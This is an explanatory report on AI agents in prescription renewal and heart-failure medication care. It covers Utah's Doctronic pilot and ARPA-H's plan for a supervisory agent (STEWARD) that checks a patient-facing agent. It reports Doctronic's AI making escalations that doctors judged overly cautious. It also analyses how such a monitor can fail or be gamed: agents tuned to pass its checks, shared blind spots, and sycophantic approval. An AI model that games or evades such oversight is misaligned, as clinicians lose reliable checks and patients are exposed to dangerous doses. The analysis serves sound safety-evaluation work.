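Other studies with real patients, such as Google's clinic study of AMIE, have tested only an AI's advice. The telehealth company Doctronic compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video or online visits. It summarized the results in its application to the state of Utah, which is included in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases, and their treatment plans aligned in 99.2 percent. Experts reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed and judged the AI's performance better in 36 percent of them. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study.

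Treatment plans can match even when the diagnosis is wrong, especially in urgent care, where rest and fluids suit many illnesses. This is less likely in heart failure, because an agent that mistakes the type with reduced ejection fraction for the type with preserved ejection fraction will propose a different set of drugs.

Atman's planned run in shadow mode will provide the same kind of evidence. It can show how often the system's proposals match what doctors did, and which proposals look dangerous. But patients will take the doses their doctors chose, so the run can't show how they would have fared on the doses the system proposed.

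### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic began renewing prescriptions in Utah in January 2026, after the state agreed to suspend some of its rules for a year. A patient proves their identity and photographs the label on their medicine. The AI then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, changes in the patient's health, and any blood tests that are due. It also checks a national database for a more recent prescription. If it finds no problems, it can send the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days; otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor.

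The service costs $4 and covers about 190 medicines, including drugs for blood pressure and diabetes, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

Utah has since approved other pilots. Legion's AI renews psychiatric medicines, such as common antidepressants, for patients already taking them. Nolla Health's AI, announced in October, writes first prescriptions for acne. In all three pilots, doctors check less of the AI's work as the number of cases grows. The table draws on Doctronic's agreement, a fact sheet from the Utah Department of Commerce, and *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

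| Pilot | Doctor approves each prescription first | Doctor reviews each decision afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5 to 10% of renewals each month |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Sample each week |

Published accounts disagree about Doctronic's stages. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, applies the first limit to each class of drug, as Nonalgorithmic does. That would keep doctors involved for much longer. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser second stage, in which the company checks only 10 percent of cases. If the AI made a serious mistake in one renewal out of 100, reviewing all of the next 1,000 would turn up about ten,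 while a 10 percent sample would probably contain only one.

The pilot is also less autonomous than its reputation suggests. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every refill order, although the company expected to automate them fully soon. The agreement rates the state has published come from this first stage, in which the AI drafts renewals for doctors to approve, so they don't show what happens when it acts alone.

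### How often doctors agreed with the AI

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent. Doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, before deciding on the rest. They judged 31 percent of the escalations overly cautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

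These figures mean that the AI and the doctors agreed in about 85 percent of cases. The doctors thought about 74 percent of all the requests could go ahead, so a program that renewed everything would have matched them 74 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which allows for this, is roughly 0.6. That is much better than ChatGPT and DeepSeek did on heart failure prescribing, though deciding whether to continue a drug is easier than deciding whether to start one.

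Doctronic has publicly given a higher figure, saying that its AI agrees with human doctors 97 percent of the time. To calculate this, the company sent the renewals that the first doctor had questioned to a second doctor, and counted the AI as right if either doctor approved. Fierce Healthcare does not describe a similar second review of the renewals the first doctor had accepted, some of which another doctor might have questioned, so the 91 percent figure is fairer.

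Both numbers come from Doctronic's own physicians, who saw what the AI had recommended, which makes agreement more likely. They also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient had started using a potassium-based salt substitute and the AI never asked about it, the doctor would have had no reason to object. This kind of mistake won't show up in an agreement rate unless somebody questions the patient again. Utah's AI office has begun an independent review, which could include such questioning.

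Legion faces a stricter standard. Doctors must agree with its AI in more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Doctronic must measure how often doctors concur with its AI, but the list of benchmarks in its agreement sets no minimum. Doctronic's 91 percent would fall well short of Legion's standard, although Legion's narrower list of drugs should make it easier for doctors to concur, and the state may count concurrence differently for the two companies.

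Doctors found some of the AI's escalations too cautious, and Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The state's AI office welcomed caution in a new system and said it was in no hurry to see it reduced. If Doctronic loosens the settings after the first stage, the AI that works alone will differ from the one the doctors checked. Michelle Mello of Stanford warned in a commentary quoted by TechTarget that vendors can make big changes to a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

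### What the Utah counts leave out

From January through September, Doctronic received 2,317 refill requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Nonalgorithmic takes these numbers from data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published. They are hard to reconcile with the AI recommending renewal 72 percent of the time. Perhaps the 72 percent covers only requests that reached a decision, and many patients gave up before then or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list. A hospital planning to rely on an ADVOCATE agent should want to know what share of cases the agent completes, because its staff must handle the rest.

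Doctronic also reports no adverse events. After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company rated the cases in which its doctors disagreed with the AI as minor-to-moderate risk at most. A separate team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses.

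But the agreement requires Doctronic to report only the harms it becomes aware of. Someone whose kidneys get worse on a renewed medicine may see a different doctor or an emergency room doctor who doesn't connect the problem to an online refill. Even if the company had followed every patient perfectly, finding no serious harm in 600 renewals would still be compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 200.

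The benefits are just as uncertain. The state said at three months that it had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of the measurements for later. Faster renewals could plausibly help people with heart failure, since a patient who runs out of carvedilol for two weeks loses its protection. To find out, Utah would have to compare how often Doctronic's users run out of their medicines with how often similar patients who don't use it do.

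For heart failure, automatic renewals could delay dose increases. Most patients in the CHAMP-HF registry stayed on doses below target, and an AI that isn't allowed to change a dose will keep renewing the low one. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, partly because doctors use renewals to reassess the patient and adjust the dose. Doctronic argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. Where that is true, the AI's questions may be an improvement, and it could also help by flagging patients who have been on a starting dose for months.

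### First prescriptions for acne

Nolla's AI has a harder job than Doctronic's in one respect, because no doctor has already chosen the drug, so it has to assess the patient's skin and pick a treatment. Its mistakes should do less damage, though, since it can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. This may be why Utah lets doctors stop approving its prescriptions after 100 patients, compared with 250 for Doctronic.

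The pilot began only this autumn, and acne treatments often take two or three months to work, so it is too early to judge. Its results may be easier to trust because Utah's agreement with Nolla provides for state-vetted auditors to receive patient data, with names removed, for statistical checks (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The state also announced outside evaluators along with its new pilots, which include physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

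A health system could copy Utah's stages for a heart failure agent, but not its numbers. In STRONG-HF, about 3 percent of the patients on fast titration developed high potassium. Among 250 similar patients, a hospital should expect about eight cases even if the agent makes no mistakes. If the agent doubled the risk, there would be about 17. Doctors reviewing the cases one at a time might find each dose increase reasonable, and they would need a comparison group to see that the total was too high.

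### How large a trial would have to be

None of these studies or pilots has reported how hospital stays or deaths differed from those in a comparison group. The Stanford trial had a comparison group, so it is convincing evidence that the assistant changed doses and lowered blood sugar over eight weeks. Higher doses would also be a reasonable sign of benefit in heart failure with reduced ejection fraction, but to show benefit in heart failure with preserved ejection fraction, a trial would have to count hospital stays or measure how patients feel and function.

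A trial measuring deaths and readmissions would need many more patients. Nayak and colleagues needed only 16 per group because they were looking for a very large effect, a rise from 40 to 84 percent in the share of patients reaching the goal. If an ADVOCATE agent reduced deaths and readmissions as much as STRONG-HF did, from about 23 to 15 percent, a trial would need roughly 370 patients per group to have the same 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit. Among stable outpatients, whose risk might fall from 10 to 8 percent, it would need about 3,200 per group. A trial comparing the agent with pharmacists following the same rules would probably have to be larger still, because the difference in effect would be smaller.

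## Using one AI to check another

A large trial can show whether an agent helps patients on average, but it can't stop an individual bad dose increase. In most medical AI, a clinician is responsible for catching such errors. According to Brodeur and colleagues, companies with LLM chatbots for patients have mostly had licensed clinicians read the transcripts and approve any prescription. The company Hippocratic AI limits its agents to low-risk tasks that involve no diagnosis, and the agents can hand patients over to nurses. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) proposes that an AI take the patient's history but give no individual advice until a doctor has reviewed its findings.

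If a doctor needs three minutes to check each dose change the agent proposes, 10,000 proposals take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. That is much faster than seeing 10,000 patients, but the agent still can't treat more patients than its reviewers have time for. ARPA-H therefore wants the supervisory agent to approve routine proposals and send clinicians only the doubtful ones.

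The supervisory agent would also keep monitoring the patient-facing agent after it goes into use. ARPA-H says there is no clear way to ensure that clinical agents stay safe and effective at scale. An agent that passes every test before release may still get worse when its developer updates the software or a hospital changes how it records blood tests.

### What the supervisory agent has to do

ARPA-H requires the supervisory agent to read what the patient says and what the patient-facing agent says or proposes in response, and then make four judgments. The table shows these judgments for the 68-year-old woman who felt dizzy and had switched to a potassium-based salt.

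| Judgment | Question about raising her sacubitril/valsartan |
|---|---|
| Risk | Could the higher dose hurt her, and could waiting hurt her? |
| Urgency | Does she need attention today? |
| Accuracy | Do her records and the phone call support the facts behind the proposal? |
| Uncertainty | Is anything important unknown, such as her potassium since she changed salt? |

Based on these judgments, the supervisory agent lets the action go ahead or sends it to a clinician. It must also log everything the patient-facing agent does, watch for gradual declines in that agent's performance, follow changes in clinical guidelines, and send regulators data with patients' identities removed. A shared communication protocol would let it take control of the patient-facing agent during a conversation or change that agent's settings.

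If the patient-facing agent's reasoning deteriorates, the supervisory agent has to stop it and switch it to a "safe mode", which the solicitation doesn't define. A sensible version would block new dose changes but let the agent keep answering simple questions and calling clinicians. Stopping the agent is also risky, because a patient who is rapidly gaining fluid may need a different diuretic dose that day. If a faulty update affected 5,000 patients at once, the clinic would have to look after all of them, so a health system would need staff ready before it turned the agent on.

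ARPA-H wants the supervisory agent to judge the risk of inaction as well as action. If it only checked proposals, it would miss a dose increase that the patient-facing agent never proposed, so it would also have to look for patients who are overdue for an increase or a blood test. Most of the severe errors in the study by Wu and colleagues were omissions like these.

The supervisory agent must also work for other diseases and with other companies' agents, and Stanford has to seek FDA qualification for it as a tool for developing medical devices. ARPA-H strongly prefers that it be open source. Warraich told Fierce Healthcare that this would be "really nice", though he expects the patient-facing agents to be proprietary. Publishing the code would let outside researchers look for weaknesses. But it would also let a company tune its agent to pass the supervisor's checks without making it safer,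 so the independent evaluator would need test cases that the companies had never seen.

### Stanford's three stages

Stanford calls its system STEWARD, short for Safety, Trust, Evaluation and Watchdog for Embedded Agentic Care Delivery. Vuong (2026), in *Project seeks to create oversight for AI use in healthcare*, reports that the team is receiving $14.9 million. That would leave about $13 million of ADVOCATE's budget for Atman, Duke and Johns Hopkins.

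Euan Ashley, a professor of medicine, leads the project with Akshay Chaudhari, from radiology, and Roxana Daneshjou, from biomedical data science. Chaudhari and Daneshjou already had an ARPA-H contract worth up to $4.8 million to automate the evaluation of chatbots for patients (Stanford Medicine, 2024).

ARPA-H describes STEWARD as a "compute-escalating pipeline", in which each stage uses more computing power than the one before. The first stage filters outliers. According to Vuong, it checks whether the patient and the recommendation are comparable to data from clinical trials, and uses past decisions and existing guidelines where no such data exist. The second stage applies rules to verify the information behind the recommendation, including the patient's medical history, the dose and any drug interactions. In the third stage, an auditing agent examines the reasoning and the treatment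 decision in depth. It gives a reason for each claim, and clinicians can inspect these reasons.

Each stage costs more than the one before because it has more to read. An outlier filter can compare a few dozen numbers in a fraction of a second. A rules check looks up particular entries in the record. An auditing agent may have to read a whole phone call, years of notes and several guidelines, calling an LLM many times. The table gives an example for 10,000 proposed actions in which the first two stages send one in ten to the auditor. All the prices are assumptions.

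| Stage | Actions checked | Cost per action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier filter | 10,000 | $0.001 | $10 |
| Rules | 10,000 | $0.01 | $100 |
| Auditing agent | 1,000 | $1 | $1,000 |

The total is $1,110, compared with $10,000 for auditing everything. But the saving is worthwhile only if the dangerous proposals are among the 1,000. Suppose the patient-facing agent has failed to record the woman's new salt and proposes the higher dose. The outlier filter passes her because plenty of trial patients had an ejection fraction near 32 percent and a potassium of 4.8, and the dose is the normal next step. The rules pass her too, because her record shows no new source of potassium. The auditing agent could have found the salt in the phone call, but it never receives her case.

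A better auditor doesn't help with cases like hers. If the first two stages hold back or send to the auditor only 80 percent of the dangerous proposals, STEWARD can't catch more than 80 percent. For STEWARD to catch 95 percent with an auditor that detects 98 percent of the errors it reviews, the first two stages could miss no more than about 3 percent.

Stanford could avoid this problem by auditing every dose change. At a dollar each, 10,000 audits would cost less than one $15,000 hospital stay. A short delay wouldn't matter either, since the patient has usually been on the old dose for at least two weeks. The quick stages make more sense for what the agent says in conversation, where a patient who mentions chest pain can't wait for a long audit. Stanford could still send the auditor a random sample of anything it otherwise chose not to audit. If 60 dangerous proposals were hidden among 9,000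 cleared ones, auditing one in 20 would turn up about three. That wouldn't protect the other patients, but it would show that the filter was clearing dangerous proposals.

The outlier filter could also make the supervisory agent too conservative. A filter trained on the decisions of doctors like those in the CHAMP-HF registry, who left most patients below target doses, could flag a correct dose increase and accept a patient staying on a starting dose for years. The risk depends on how much weight Stanford gives past decisions relative to guidelines.

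Ashley told Vuong that there are often several correct answers and that STEWARD focuses on "the smaller number of potential wrong answers". This suits dose decisions, because two good cardiologists may disagree about which drug to raise first. But leaving the dose alone is also defensible on most days and becomes wrong only when the agent does it month after month, so STEWARD would have to judge the whole course of treatment to detect this error.

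The team and ARPA-H also describe STEWARD's purpose differently. ARPA-H wants to remove the need for clinicians to approve each output. Ashley described STEWARD as an assistive tool that gives physicians more time for specialized decisions, and the researchers don't plan for it to automate the medical process. But Chaudhari expects that physicians can concentrate on complex cases if simpler ones run autonomously or more efficiently.

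Chaudhari also thinks Stanford has the easier job: "It's usually harder to be an artist than to be the critic." Warraich expected the opposite. Chaudhari is probably right when the evidence is already in the record or the phone call, since checking a stated potassium level is easier than planning a patient's treatment. It is much harder to notice a question the patient-facing agent should have asked but didn't.

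### Ten thousand proposals

An example with assumed figures shows how much work a supervisory agent could save and what it could miss. Suppose patient-facing agents propose 10,000 actions, and 3 percent are seriously wrong. The supervisory agent catches 95 percent of the wrong ones and mistakenly flags 5 percent of the sound ones.

| | Seriously wrong | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to a clinician | 285 | 485 | 770 |
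| Allowed to go ahead | 15 | 9,215 | 9,230 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Without any check, one action in 33 would be seriously wrong. Among the actions the supervisory agent allows, about one in 615 is. Clinicians review 770 cases instead of 10,000. These are the difficult cases, so each might take ten minutes rather than three, but reviewing them all would still take about 128 hours instead of 500.

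Only 37 percent of the flagged cases are real errors, because sound proposals far outnumber wrong ones. That share falls as the patient-facing agent improves. If only 0.3 percent of its proposals were wrong, the same supervisory agent would flag about 28 real errors and 499 sound proposals. A clinician would then open roughly 18 flagged cases to find one error, and might well stop looking carefully. To prevent this, Stanford would have to keep lowering the false alarm rate.

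If the supervisory agent has the same weakness as the patient-facing agent and can't detect a fifth of the errors, it misses all 60 of those. It catches 95 percent of the other 240 and misses 12, so 72 serious errors go ahead instead of 15.

The clinic would have no reason to suspect anything. Clinicians would receive 713 cases instead of 770, so they would have slightly less work. The supervisory agent's log would list 9,287 approved actions, with no sign that 72 of them were dangerous.

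### Keeping the two systems independent

ARPA-H requires the supervisory agent to be developed and trained independently, partly to prevent overfitting. A supervisor trained alongside one agent could learn that agent's habits and do badly with others. ARPA-H also wants to reduce "AI sycophancy", the tendency of an LLM to agree with what it reads. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, models repeated some of a clinician's harmful suggestions. A supervisory agent could likewise approve a dose increase because the argument for it is fluent. It might do better if it reviewed the patient's record and phone call and reached its own recommendation before seeing the other agent's proposal.

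But other parts of the solicitation make the systems less independent. The developers have to pool data access and resources and combine their agents into one product. Both agents will learn from the same health systems' records and from clinicians' corrections. OpenAI is a partner of Stanford, according to Vuong, and also of UpDoc (2026). If both teams used the same OpenAI model and it failed to recognize that a certain brand of low-sodium salt contained potassium, both agents could miss the problem in the woman's remark.

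Running the same model several times and keeping its most common answer is a weak substitute for checking it with a separate model, because an error the model makes nearly every time will also be its most common answer.

Stanford's rules stage is independent in a different way, because its fixed rules will flag a potassium of 5.7 whatever argument is made for ignoring it. *ClinGuard* (2026) describes a separate supervisory layer that relies on such rules and gives no clinical advice, so its behavior is highly reproducible across hospitals. The layer is a proof of concept, and its developers claim no safety benefit or reduction in workload. Separate sets of rules can also share weaknesses. Atman's engine and STEWARD's second stage may both follow the same heart failure guidelines, and if neither has a field for tomorrow's colonoscopy, both will approve the dose increase.

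The systems could also grow more alike over time. If companies retrain their agents on the feedback that STEWARD's third stage provides to improve accuracy, the agents should make fewer of the errors STEWARD can detect, and STEWARD will miss a growing share of those that remain. Clinicians would have to check some of the actions STEWARD approved to find out whether this was happening.

### How AI reviewers have performed

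STEWARD is at an early stage, and the team hasn't yet run the clinical studies that will test its reliability, so the 95 and 5 percent in the example are guesses. Related systems give some idea of what can go wrong, but they don't provide a catch rate for heart failure.

*Supplementary Table 1* lists faults that developers found in a clinical AI system, including one from March 2026 involving a test patient on digoxin, an old heart drug whose useful dose is close to a poisonous one. The patient had too much digoxin in the blood, low potassium, a slow pulse and disturbed vision, which together strongly suggest poisoning. An AI reviewer, the system's only judge of urgency, marked the case for routine review. The developers then added a fixed rule that marks such drug dangers as urgent. This is only one test case, but it is a good reason to keep fixed rules alongside an LLM reviewer.

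An AI's confidence may also be a poor guide to which cases need a human. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) describes a system in which AI agents review one another's work and pass risky cases to higher tiers and sometimes to a clinician. The agents' confidence was often higher when the system requested human review, which makes sense because an agent can be very sure that a patient is in danger. A supervisory agent that called clinicians only when it was unsure would miss such patients, so ARPA-H has good reason to ask for separate judgments of risk and uncertainty.

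False alarms are common as well. The grading software that Wu and colleagues used often reported omissions that weren't there, and in a clinic each false report could send a doctor an unnecessary message. Utah's doctors judged nearly a third of the escalations by Doctronic's AI to be overly cautious. In the example, 63 percent of the supervisory agent's flags are unnecessary.

Researchers are working on a similar problem in radiology. Hospitals commonly leave radiology AI unmonitored after installing it, so radiologists have to work out for themselves which results to trust (Fang, Johnston, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025). The team's Ensembled Monitoring Model, modeled on clinical consensus, uses a group of models to indicate how much confidence a particular result deserves. The FDA is also paying Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to develop a "jury" of LLMs that grades AI-written radiology reports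 across a million exams (Pennic, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*, 2026). A jury has an advantage in radiology because every member can examine the same scan, whereas in heart failure care, adding jurors won't reveal how much salt a patient eats if nobody has asked.

STEWARD's written reasons should help clinicians check its work if the reasons are sound. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes Decision2Care, an agent that records the evidence available at each stage and the probability it gave each option. The paper suggests removing a result from the chart to see whether the agent was relying on it. Stanford could do this by deleting the mention of salt from the record of the woman's phone call. If STEWARD still objected to the higher dose and gave the same explanation, the salt could not have been the real reason. The evaluation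 of Decision2Care used only past cases, and the cost of clinicians' review is unknown.

### How well people review AI

Clinicians make mistakes as reviewers too. When most warnings are needless, people start dismissing them without much thought, which is called alert fatigue. In PROMPT-HF and a home monitoring trial, clinicians left many alerts unanswered, though some surely had good reasons.

The opposite mistake is over-trust, when a reviewer approves a proposal because the machine made it. Utah's doctors questioned some of the renewals that Doctronic's AI recommended, but nobody knows how many bad ones they approved, and they may become less careful after thousands of good ones. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, physicians trusted the AI too little and left out many of its good suggestions.

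*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, uses radiology as an example. Radiologists compare the AI's output with the image, earlier scans and the AI's known faults, and consider how confident they are given their current workload. They are generally free to accept or ignore the result. A heart failure clinician with 40 flagged cases and a full waiting room would have the same freedom but less evidence to check the AI against, because there is no image to look at again.

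Omissions are especially easy for a reviewer to overlook, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* reproduces a tidy note in which the AI did not mention that the patient's next steps might require hospital care.

The comparison between the two arrangements depends on how many errors clinicians miss. Suppose they catch 80 percent of the errors they review. If they check all 10,000 proposals, they miss 60 of the 300 errors. If the supervisory agent sends them 770 cases containing 285 errors, they miss 57, and the 15 errors the agent didn't send bring the total to 72. With the supervisory agent, 12 more serious errors get through, but clinicians review 92 percent fewer cases. They might also catch a larger share of the errors on the shorter list, because more than a third of its cases are real errors,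 compared with 3 percent of the full list.

If the two AI systems share the weakness described earlier, the total rises to about 118, nearly twice as many as when clinicians check everything. Health systems could measure both problems by planting proposals they know to be wrong, such as a spironolactone increase for a patient with high potassium. They would count how many the supervisory agent flagged and how many of those the clinicians rejected. Clinicians would have to write the planted errors, because an LLM might leave out the kinds it can't recognize.

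## What doctors and patients say about AI acting without approval

ARPA-H wants AI to approve routine dose changes because it thinks there are too few clinicians to check them all. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, also wants more people to get heart care, but is wary of letting AI deliver it without a doctor's oversight.

### What counts as oversight

ARPA-H argues in its solicitation that an agent is likely to have a larger effect the more it can do alone, because the shortage of clinicians is getting worse. The agency's selection rules reflected this view and, according to Apadula, favored proposals that made automation integral to the design rather than incidental.

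John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, agreed in January that AI can help doctors reach more patients. But "heart care is complex, and mistakes in diagnosis or treatment can be life-threatening," he said in a statement that Fierce Healthcare published.

Leaving patients on low doses is also dangerous, but doctors might not need long to approve the changes. If a patient needs eight changes to reach full treatment and a doctor spends three minutes on each, that comes to 24 minutes per patient. Approving the changes for all of the roughly 3.4 million Americans who have heart failure with reduced ejection fraction would take about 760 doctors working full time for a year. The agent could still phone every patient each week, since most calls wouldn't lead to a new dose.

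So the shortage of doctors is a weaker argument for autonomy than it first appears. ARPA-H has a better argument in the alert trials, because doctors often ignored the messages. The AMA could respond by pointing to the remote programs that assigned staff to review doses.

The dispute also depends on what Whyte means by "clear physician oversight". If a doctor can provide it by setting limits in advance, as in UpDoc's approach to insulin, the AMA could accept much of what ARPA-H wants. If it means a doctor must approve every dose change, the AMA opposes one of the program's main goals.

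The two sides could agree that AI should not replace doctors and still disagree about whether it needs their approval, since an agent could raise doses on its own without replacing any cardiologists. ARPA-H's January announcement calls for AI that "complements, not replaces, clinicians", and the American Heart Association told Fierce Healthcare that it doesn't view AI as a replacement for cardiologists or other health professionals.

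The American Heart Association supports the program and wants evidence from it. In the Duke Clinical Research Institute's announcement, Manesh Patel, the association's president and the head of Duke's team, says AI is reshaping medicine with "great promise but little proof" and should face the same testing as any drug or device. Mariell Jessup, the association's chief science and medical officer, says in the same announcement that the patients who could benefit most from new technology are often the last to get it. Their statements support testing the agents early in rural clinics, but neither of them says how much the agents should do alone.

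ARPA-H shares some of the AMA's concern, and warns in its solicitation that patients and clinicians could quickly lose trust in agents if health systems deploy them unsafely. A health system might require doctors to approve the agent's actions at first, even if it expected the agent to do well without approval, because one widely reported death could end the program.

### Doctors' worries and their present use of AI

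Ravi Tripathi, chief informatics officer at Ohio State's medical center, thinks AI should help patients prepare for a conversation with their doctors, who would still decide on the plan. "The artificial intelligence doesn't understand your story," Tripathi said in a statement from Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026). Tripathi was talking about people who use AI to make health decisions on their own, but Ohio State is also part of the Duke team that will test ADVOCATE's agents.

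An agent that reads a patient's records and calls the patient every week might have more information about the patient's recent health than a cardiologist who sees the patient twice a year. But it would have only the information in the records and what the patient tells it.

Some clinicians also worry about losing their skills. *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which publishes the medical reference UpToDate. In the survey, 74 percent of clinicians expected loss of skills to be one of the greatest risks of relying too much on AI, and just over two-thirds of patients shared the concern. A doctor who no longer adjusted heart failure medicines would still receive the cases that the agent couldn't handle, which would often be the hardest.

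Many clinicians rarely adjust these medicines now, so they have little practice to lose. The risk seems greater for young cardiologists, who learn to recognize unusual cases partly by treating many ordinary ones. A hospital could have them manage some patients without the agent.

Most doctors surveyed already use AI, but mainly for work that someone checks before it affects a patient. An AMA survey found that 81 percent of physicians use AI to follow medical research and help with records, about twice the rate in 2023, according to Pain News Network's *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare*. About three-quarters thought AI could help with patient care, while about 40 percent were both excited and worried about it. Doctors who welcome software that drafts notes may still object to software that changes prescriptions.

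A Gallup survey published in November found that 89 percent of health care providers had used AI in the past year, for tasks such as checking medicines and gathering symptoms. Only 20 percent had received formal training, according to *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026). Doctors who prescribe ADVOCATE's agent will need to know where it tends to fail, which they won't learn from using a note-writing program.

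### How the question changes patients' answers

The most detailed recent survey of the public comes from the Pew Research Center, which questioned 3,488 US adults in June 2026. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports their answers on eight tasks. For each, they could accept AI working alone, accept it only if a human did a final review, or reject it entirely.

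For translation, 52 percent wanted a human to do the final review, and 26 percent would let AI work alone. For insurance claim decisions, 5 percent would let AI work alone, and 46 percent wanted no AI at all. Few people wanted AI to make diagnoses alone. Since most wanted human review even for translation, people may want it partly as a general preference, rather than because of how dangerous they think each task is.

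Pew also asked about prescription refills, which are closer to ADVOCATE's purpose. Among upper-income adults, 86 percent were open to using AI for refills, compared with 59 percent of lower-income adults. But these figures combine people who would let AI work alone with people who want a human to review its work. A refill also continues a treatment a doctor has already chosen, while ADVOCATE's agent would change the dose.

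Gallup asked more generally about AI in treatment and found that over half of Americans would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions if a clinician could review and override them (Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*). The American Hospital Association puts the figure at 56 percent and says it covers adults who had visited a primary care provider.

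Questions that don't mention an override get less favorable answers. A poll for Ohio State's medical center found 42 percent of respondents open to AI as part of their care, according to HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026). In a 2025 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 36 percent were comfortable with physicians using AI in clinical decisions, Medical Economics reported. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports that only one in four are comfortable with their doctor using AI. Its co-authors include Roxana Daneshjou and Akshay Chaudhari, two leaders of Stanford's supervisory agent project.

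| Survey | What it asked about | Comfortable or open |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2026 | AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions, with a clinician able to review and override them | 56% |
| Ohio State, 2026 | AI as part of their care | 42% |
| Annenberg, 2025 | Doctors using AI in clinical decisions | 36% |
| Pew, 2026 | AI in their own care for tasks like diagnosis and treatment | 30% |
| Handler and colleagues, 2026 | Their doctor using AI | About 25% |

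Gallup asked about AI with the most power, since the AI makes the decision, yet it got the most favorable answers. A likely reason is that respondents were told the decision could be overridden. They had also all seen a primary care provider, so they may trust the health system more than other adults do.

Yesil concludes from the Gallup survey that patients don't want autonomous software. But a clinician can be able to override a decision without having to approve it first. For example, an agent could raise a dose on its own, and the doctor could cancel the change the next day. Some respondents might have accepted this arrangement, while others probably imagined a doctor checking the prescription before they took the first pill. ARPA-H and the AMA could therefore both cite the 56 percent figure.

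Opinions on medical AI also seem unsettled. In a survey by the health policy organization United States of Care (2025), 26 percent of people said they were optimistic, 27 percent uncertain and 26 percent concerned. Survey results also conflict on whether opinion is improving. The Ohio State figure fell from 52 percent in 2024, while Vaidya reports that Gallup found patients growing more comfortable. Pew found that the public's expectations for patients' health had hardly changed since 2022.

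### Older, rural and poorer patients

ARPA-H has said its agents should help older adults with advanced heart disease who live at home. The surveys conflict on what older people think. In Pew's survey, 42 percent of adults aged 65 and over expected AI to improve patients' health, up 8 points from 2022, and 26 percent expected it to do harm. Among adults under 30, 31 percent expected improvement and 45 percent expected harm.

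But a 2025 survey from Luma Health, which sells software for communicating with patients, found that older adults were the most skeptical. Many had complicated illnesses and worried about losing face-to-face time with their doctors. Wolters Kluwer's *AI in clinical settings is creating both alignment and tension* also found that people aged 55 and over were generally less comfortable with several uses of AI. These results may be compatible with Pew's, because older people can expect AI to improve medicine and still want a doctor to manage their own medications.

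Pew's survey may also have missed many of the frailest patients. Pew interviewed only 126 of the 3,488 participants by telephone and the rest online, according to *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026). ARPA-H has in mind patients such as those too breathless to walk to the mailbox, who may be less likely to join a survey panel.

The same article reports that 24 percent of women were comfortable with AI in their own diagnosis and treatment, compared with 36 percent of men. This gap matters particularly for heart failure with preserved ejection fraction, because most people who have it are women. Among lower-income adults, 22 percent were comfortable, compared with 43 percent of those with higher incomes.

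ARPA-H hopes to bring care to underserved communities, but lower-income people have more doubts about AI. They may reasonably fear that they would get the AI while richer patients kept their doctors. A health system could respond by offering the agent to everyone and making it as easy for poorer patients to reach a human as it is for richer ones.

There is less evidence about rural patients. Wolters Kluwer's *How patients feel about using AI in healthcare* found that they cared more than urban patients about getting an answer faster from AI than from a doctor or nurse. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, by the research organization NORC, reports that people without regular access to care also trust AI slightly more. Neither result shows that these people would let AI change their heart medicines.

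### When the alternative is no doctor

In a survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025, a quarter had used AI for health information or advice, but only 4 percent of those users strongly trusted its accuracy. Raynes and Maese estimate in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that about 14 million adults had skipped a provider visit after using AI. Among recent users, 27 percent said they didn't want to pay for a visit and 14 percent said they couldn't, according to HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026).

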